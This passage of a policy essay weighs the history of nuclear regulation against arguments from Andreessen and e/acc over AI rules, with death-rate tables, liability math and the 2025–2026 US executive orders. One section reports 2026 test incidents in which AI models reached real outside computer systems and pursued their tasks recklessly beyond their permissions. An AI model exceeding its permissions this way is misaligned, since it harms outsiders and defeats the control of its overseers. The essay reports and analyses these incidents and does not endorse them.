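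*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed breakdown of American costs. It divides the cost of one common type of plant into 61 accounts and finds that indirect expenses, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Government cost reports from the period attributed much of this to a growing number of safety rules, constant redesign and low morale. In three of the four standard designs studied, the first plant built was cheaper than any later one.

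They then looked at the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Direct interference from safety inspections and similar checks accounted for about 30 percent of the increase in its cost between 1976 and 2017. The building's direct costs were only 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant, though people sometimes quote the 30 percent figure as regulation's share of nuclear costs. The figure also omits the indirect effects of safety rules, including some of the research that went into new designs. Builders also had problems of their own. According to one set of interviews, skilled workers were idle or unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked tools and materials or because crews got in one another's way.

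Regulation also made finished plants more expensive to run. Gielecki and Hewlett cite a study in which average plant staffing rose from 150 employees in 1977 to more than 1,000 in 1990, and they attribute much of the growth to safety requirements. Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) lists the NRC's expansion of requirements after accidents among many reasons construction costs rose.

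Yet utilities had begun postponing and cancelling reactors before most of these expenses arrived. American demand for electricity grew by 8.3 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, but by only 2.9 percent a year from 1974 to 1993. By September 1974 utilities had postponed 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. They never completed any reactor they ordered after 1973. Slower growth in demand would have ended the boom under any regulator, but utilities still built coal plants in the same period, and stricter nuclear rules were one reason they chose coal for the orders that remained.

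### How many lives a reactor saves

Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research publication based at Oxford, has compiled estimates of deaths from accidents and air pollution for each source of electricity. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time makes about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year (1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours × 0.9). The table shows the estimated deaths from making that much electricity from each source.

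| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths per year for 7.9 terawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | 194 |
| Gas | 2.8 | 22 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 0.2 |

A reactor therefore saves about 194 lives a year if it replaces coal and 22 if it replaces gas. Ritchie's nuclear figure includes deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, but estimates of Chernobyl's eventual toll vary widely. One of the higher mainstream forecasts, 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.2, still far below the rate for gas.

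The coal figure comes from European research of the 2000s and depends heavily on how clean the plants are. In a 2023 paper in Science, Lucas Henneman and colleagues attributed an average of about 43,000 deaths a year among older Americans to coal plants between 1999 and 2007, or roughly 22 per terawatt-hour. They estimated that the toll had fallen to 1,600 by 2020, or about two per terawatt-hour, because owners had closed many plants and fitted others with scrubbers. A new reactor would therefore have saved many more American lives in 1985 than it would today.

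Germany provides a cleaner test, because its government closed working reactors soon after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data to estimate how other power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and estimated in a 2019 working paper that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. This is strong evidence against closing reactors that are already paid for. It is weaker evidence for building new ones, because the same money might clean up or replace coal plants in another way.

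Estimates of what the world lost by not building more nuclear plants are much less reliable. Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang studied the slowdown after Chernobyl, which was concentrated in democracies, and calculated that it caused the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, attribute 2.3 million avoidable early deaths to the American stagnation after Three Mile Island. If each of those people lost ten years, the total would be 23 million years, about a sixth of the 141 million in the first study. Their estimate also starts from the goal of 1,000 plants, which demand could not have supported.

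A more modest estimate is still about 115,000 lives lost. It assumes that the United States could have run 50 more reactors from 1985 to 2005, at 60 percent of capacity, and that each would have replaced coal power that caused 22 deaths per terawatt-hour. Regulation caused only part of that loss, since some of the reactors would have failed for financial reasons anyway.

This has to be weighed against any harm the rules prevented. Benson found that reactors whose operating license reviews took 1 percent longer later reported 0.4 percent fewer safety incidents. These incidents were minor, and he warns that he cannot show that the longer reviews were the cause. Nobody can observe the serious accidents that didn't happen, but the rules would have had to prevent a disaster that killed more people than most estimates attribute to Chernobyl to balance 115,000 deaths from coal.

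### Who gained from strict nuclear rules?

Nuclear power is a likelier example of over-regulation, meaning rules that do the public more harm than good, whoever wrote them, than of regulatory capture by the companies that built reactors. The manufacturers lost business. Before 1980, American companies supplied 80 percent of the world's commercial reactors. Their home market then vanished, and European and Japanese companies built 45 percent of the world's new ones. Utilities that had spent billions on unfinished plants also lost heavily.

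The industry captured its regulator earlier, when the rules were loose, and strict rules came after it lost control. Benson describes a "uranium triangle" of utilities, the AEC and a friendly congressional committee, which protected one another's interests. It broke up in the 1970s as environmental groups went to court and James Schlesinger, the AEC's new chairman, told the industry that the agency "exists to serve the public interest". Congress then abolished the AEC and, in 1977, the committee.

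Nuclear rules do protect established companies in one respect. The NRC wrote its original requirements for conventional water-cooled reactors, and McEntush notes that a startup with a new design needs operating data to win approval but cannot run a reactor to collect it without approval. The startup also pays for the reviewers' time by the hour. This barrier favors old designs over new ones, though the agency also made the old designs harder to build.

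Sellers of coal, oil and gas gained from nuclear power's troubles and are better candidates for the role of bootlegger. Robert O. Anderson, who ran the oil company Atlantic Richfield, gave early money to Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against reactors. Makarin and his co-authors found that British members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions were more likely to speak against nuclear power after Chernobyl, and saw signs of fossil fuel influence in American politics too. This is evidence that fossil fuel interests encouraged opposition to nuclear power, but not that they shaped the AEC's licensing rules. The courts, local opponents and the agency's own doubts about safety explain those rules well enough.

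### Loosening the rules since 2025

Congress had already told the NRC to become more efficient in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which also cut fees for companies with new designs. President Trump went much further on May 23, 2025. In four executive orders, he told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. He also set a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, about four times the present level. The orders created a program in which the Energy Department, rather than the NRC, would authorize test reactors, three of which were supposed to achieve a chain reaction by July 4, 2026. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, and in January 2026 the Energy Department dropped ALARA from its own rules. NPR reported that month that the department had also cut hundreds of pages of safety requirements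 for the test reactors and had shown the new versions to the companies before the public saw them.

Some of the people who want looser rules have a financial interest in the outcome. a16z led a 2023 investment in Radiant, a startup in the test program, and McEntush's essay presents Radiant's reactor as an example of safer design. Sam Altman chaired Oklo, another company in the program, until April 2025, and Chris Wright, the energy secretary, sat on Oklo's board before he took office. Letting companies see new rules before the public does, under an official who recently helped direct one of them, is much closer to the classic pattern of capture than anything in the 1970s.

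The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, makes that argument in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). The paper, by Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, contends that the government is using a supposed AI race with China to justify weaker nuclear safety standards, and that White House control is destroying the NRC's independence. It also objects to using AI to speed up licensing paperwork. Its point about independence is stronger than its defense of existing radiation limits, because a regulator can relax an excessive limit and remain free to refuse a dangerous reactor. The expected benefit of building reactors quickly is also smaller than it was in the 1970s, because a reactor built for a data center today is more likely to replace gas, which would save about 22 lives a year, than coal, which would save about 194.

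Early results give little evidence about cost or safety. In November 2025 Valar Atomics, a startup in the test program, announced that it had achieved a chain reaction, but the experiment produced almost no power. In March 2026 the NRC gave TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, a permit to build a reactor in Wyoming after a faster review than planned. TerraPower had applied in 2024, before Trump's orders. It won't be clear whether the new rules make nuclear electricity cheaper without making it more dangerous until companies have finished commercial plants and run them for years.

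## Does the nuclear lesson apply to AI?

Strict nuclear rules probably led to more deaths because the coal plants that ran in place of reactors were more dangerous. For the same lesson to apply to AI, going without a new model would have to be more dangerous than having it. Andreessen thinks it is, but he also notes that plutonium is hard to come by, whereas AI is "math and code", which anyone can learn from free courses and open-source software. He concludes that only a totalitarian government could stop AI.

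This makes control of AI look more oppressive than control of reactors, but it weakens his warning, since rules can't stall a technology that nobody can stop. AI can't be stopped and rules could stall it only if the two claims are about different things. Governments can't recall models that people have already downloaded, but they could slow the training of new frontier models, which takes data centers nearly as hard to hide as a reactor.

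### Safety without AI-specific rules

Andreessen would start with existing criminal law. Hacking into the Pentagon, stealing from a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and in a16z's text of his June 2023 essay he says he is "not aware of a single actual bad use" of AI that is still legal. If somebody finds one, he would ban that use but not the technology. He also wants governments and companies to use AI to defend against hackers, terrorists and disease. To counter faked videos, he proposes a system of cryptographic signatures that lets people prove a recording is genuine.

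He would let large companies and startups build AI as fast as they can, with no regulatory barriers to open source. He also wants the United States to outpace China, because he expects the Chinese government to use AI to control its population and to export that system abroad. Since he considers Chinese dominance the greatest risk, he treats speed as a safety measure.

Andreessen rejects even mild rules because he expects them to grow. He watched governments and activists press social media companies to remove content, and he thinks any framework for restricting the worst material soon attracts demands to restrict more. He calls this slippery slope "an inevitability". The state AI laws have not followed that pattern so far, since legislators raised the laws' thresholds.

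In his notes on Andreessen's essay, Alan Jacobs asks who would build all these defenses if government is supposed to stay out of the way. This objection only partly succeeds, because Andreessen does give government a role as a partner and customer. His reliance on criminal law is a bigger weakness. The main American hacking statute punishes people who *intentionally* enter a computer without authorization, so it is hard to apply when a model breaks into a system that the model's owner never told it to touch.

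### Why e/acc trusts many developers over one authority

Effective accelerationists argue that competition would make AI safer. Beff Jezos and bayeslord base this on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. If half the products in a market grow by 20 percent a year and the other half don't grow, the average growth rate is 10 percent, and after a year it rises to about 10.9 percent because the faster-growing products have gained share. If half grew by 50 percent and half shrank by 30 percent, the average would also start at 10 percent but would reach about 24.5 percent a year later. Selection works faster when there is more variety, so effective accelerationists oppose rules that make every developer do the same thing.

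The two founders also doubt that a central authority could know enough to steer a chaotic system. They argue that regulators use simple models of it and that information loses accuracy as it travels up a hierarchy. Andreessen makes the same argument in the manifesto, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the people closest to the buyer have the useful knowledge in an economy.

Their other argument is that power over AI should not be concentrated. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, an interview from December 2023, Verdon compares society to a quantum computer, whose designers spread information across many parts so that no single fault can destroy it. He argues that if a few people control AI, anyone who corrupts them controls it too. OpenAI's board had recently fired Sam Altman and nearly broken up the company. Verdon fears a "government backed AI cartel",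 and wants open-source models to stay close behind the leaders so that no company can dominate the market.

This is e/acc's best argument, and it doesn't depend on the movement's claims about thermodynamics. A law that reserved the strongest models for a few licensed companies would make those companies a target for anyone who wanted to seize power. The argument is much weaker against a law that makes companies publish their safety plans, because publication spreads information.

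The founders' example of local control conflicts with some of their allies' position on state AI laws. According to diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), an unofficial transcript of a conversation with Andreessen, Jezos praised the American response to COVID because the states tried different policies and learned from the results, while China tried only one. COVID is an odd example of success, since more than a million Americans died and infected people crossed state lines. But if this reasoning is right, California and New York should be free to try different AI laws, which a16z's political fund wants to prevent.

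Verdon told Lex Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and that customers will therefore avoid unreliable products and pay independent auditors to check them. He compares the process to breeding wolves into dogs.

Liability works well when the company can pay for the damage. Suppose a company worth $10 billion releases a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. Nuclear power ran into this problem early. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability and promised public money for part of the rest.

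### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Trial and error has a good record, including in nuclear power. The accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor but caused no immediate deaths, and within the year American utilities had set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share what they learned. An accelerationist can reasonably say that engineers would have learned more if they had built more reactors. But they could learn from the accident only because they were still able to investigate it afterward and because somebody published the findings. Incident reports, which California's SB 53 requires, help people learn by trial and error.

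Fisher's theorem also assumes that the population survives its failures. The average improves when a bad product loses customers, but not when it kills the customers of every other company. Jezos granted in the conversation with Andreessen that more variance brings "more potential for downside", and answered that it brings more upside too, which is a good answer only if the losses have a limit.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision can't be reversed, keeping the option open while learning more has a value of its own. In a made-up example, a technology has a 95 percent chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 100, and a 5 percent chance of being harmful. The harm is 1,000 if permanent and 20 if people can quickly reverse it. Waiting a year cuts the benefit to 90. The table gives the average result of each choice.

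| | Release now | Wait and find out whether it is safe | Wait, learn nothing, then release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent harm | 45 | 85.5 | 35.5 |
| Reversible harm | 94 | 85.5 | 84.5 |

If the harm is reversible, releasing now is best, as accelerationists believe. If the harm is permanent, waiting is much better, but only if people learn something in the meantime. Accelerationists can therefore fairly ask what people would learn during a pause. A six-month moratorium with no research plan would be hard to defend, but a test that can catch a dangerous model before release is easier to justify.

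Matthew Yglesias, in his newsletter Slow Boring, accepts much of Andreessen's account of nuclear history. He agrees that activists in the 1970s helped make reactors uneconomic, and is angry about it. But he argues that fission is dangerous, that its waste has to be stored safely, and that shops shouldn't sell tactical nuclear weapons. Even if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is far too strict, he writes, the best amount of regulation isn't zero. He accuses Andreessen of assuming that because technology as a whole is beneficial, each particular technology is too, which would make even progress in manufacturing fentanyl good.

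Accelerationists can fall back on the more careful position that some technologies are harmful but officials are bad at identifying which. Yglesias's examples still weaken that position, because governments did distinguish reactors from bombs, even though both use the same physics. Almost nobody wants a free market in bombs. The history of reactors can't show whether a future AI system will be more like a reactor or a bomb.

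### Harm without a will to harm

Andreessen expects only limited harm from AI because he thinks it has no goals and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He considers the opposite view untestable and asks how anyone would know that a danger zone was near.

In 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta each acknowledged that some of their models had entered real outside computer systems during tests. In the cases Anthropic described in September, the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

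Unlike a toaster, those models took steps toward their task that their developers did not intend, and those steps affected outsiders' computers. That is true whether or not the models wanted anything. The incidents also answer part of the complaint about testability, because evaluators can check the prediction that a capable model will sometimes exceed its permissions to finish a task, and it held in these tests.

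These cases don't establish that AI could cause human extinction. The developers had asked the models to break into something, and a human error gave the models real targets. To cause extinction, a system would also have to keep operating despite people's efforts to stop it and have some means of killing nearly everyone. There is much less evidence for those steps, and Andreessen's demand for a testable claim is still fair there. But he also wrote that people control AI, and in these cases their control failed.

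### Counting the lives that delay costs

Andreessen calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His examples include deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He also cites William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create. If so, a delay that costs AI companies $1 billion might cost everyone else $49 billion. In the conversation that diyhpl.us transcribed, he also blamed slow growth for turning politics into a fight over fixed resources.

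Suppose that AI would prevent a million of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, and that a safety rule delays this benefit by six months. 500,000 people would die who could have been saved. With about eight billion people alive, the rule would save as many lives, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by one in 16,000. Someone who thinks AI might well kill everyone would readily accept the rule, while someone who considers that idea a category error would see no benefit to offset the 500,000 deaths.

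Nobody knows the quantities that matter here. AI may save far more than a million lives a year, or far fewer if clinical trials hold up new medicines however good the software is. Requiring a developer to publish a safety plan might delay a model by a few days or not at all, while requiring a license might delay it by a year. The reduction in risk is the least certain quantity, and a rule could even increase risk if the delay let a more careless developer take the lead. With eight billion lives in the calculation, almost any invented probability can justify almost any rule, so accelerationists are right to ask where the probability came from.

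Verdon refuses to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. He told Lex Fridman that small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially, and that people evolved to dwell on frightening futures. But the same chaos would make it impossible to forecast how many lives AI will save. An accelerationist who accepts Verdon's argument has to stop calling it murder to slow AI down, until someone can identify a specific treatment that a specific rule held back.

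### The Boeing 737 MAX

Andreessen uses regulatory capture to mean rules that keep competitors out. A captured regulator can also require too little of a company, and the Boeing 737 MAX is a grim example. Boeing developed the plane in a hurry to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, and it added software that could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of its certification work. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and it admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

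The planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 and killed 346 people. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency still let the fleet fly and grounded it only after the second crash, when China and many other countries had already done so.

The case weakens the idea that competition produces safety by itself, because competition with Airbus was one reason Boeing rushed. The market did punish Boeing, which lost more than $20 billion, but only after the deaths. The case also gives accelerationists some support, because certifying an entirely new aircraft takes longer than certifying a changed one, which encouraged Boeing to keep modifying a 1960s design. Critics who want stronger regulators would address both problems by giving the agency enough engineers so that it could judge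 new designs quickly and check the company's work itself. An AI agency that depended on developers to explain their own models would be in much the same position as the FAA.

### The June 2026 executive order

Accelerationists gained powerful allies when Donald Trump returned to office. He revoked Joe Biden's AI order in January 2025, and that December he told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Then AI developers built models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the reason the administration changed its approach.

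Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on May 21, 2026, but called off the signing. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). Trump said the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China, The Washington Times (2026) reported. He signed a revised version on June 2. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that this version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

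The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a voluntary system. Officials develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners". Taft describes this as a review before public release, but under the order the 30 days come before the earlier release to partners, whom the government helps choose.

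Much of the rest of the order resembles Andreessen's essay. It tells the attorney general to prioritize existing laws against hacking and fraud when criminals use AI. It creates a clearinghouse for government and industry to find and repair software flaws, and it aims to get defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that the May draft already ruled out mandatory licensing. The technology leaders who called Trump therefore weren't responsible for that clause, though they may have helped shorten the review.

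The order is formally voluntary, but Ropes & Gray sees "mandatory implications" in it. Once the government has a standing process for reviewing models, a company that declines to take part may struggle to explain why to federal customers, or to the public after an accident.

This leaves a dispute over who brought about case-by-case government control. Accelerationists can blame safety advocates, who spent years asking for tests before release and gave officials the idea. Safety advocates can answer that they mostly wanted legislation with published criteria, and that the people who fought it left the president to improvise when a dangerous capability arrived. Before the order, 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* had accused accelerationists of hurting their own cause by backing Trump, though the accusation concerned other policies.

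The safety advocates have the better explanation of the order's form. Advances in hacking ability would probably have forced some response under any president, but Congress had passed no general AI safety law that officials could have used to decide where to set the threshold. The security agencies might have become involved even with such a law, so opponents of legislation don't bear all the responsibility. Still, a startup can work out whether it has used the 10^26 operations that bring a model under California's law, whereas it can't look up a classified threshold and has no say in which companies the government picks as trusted partners.
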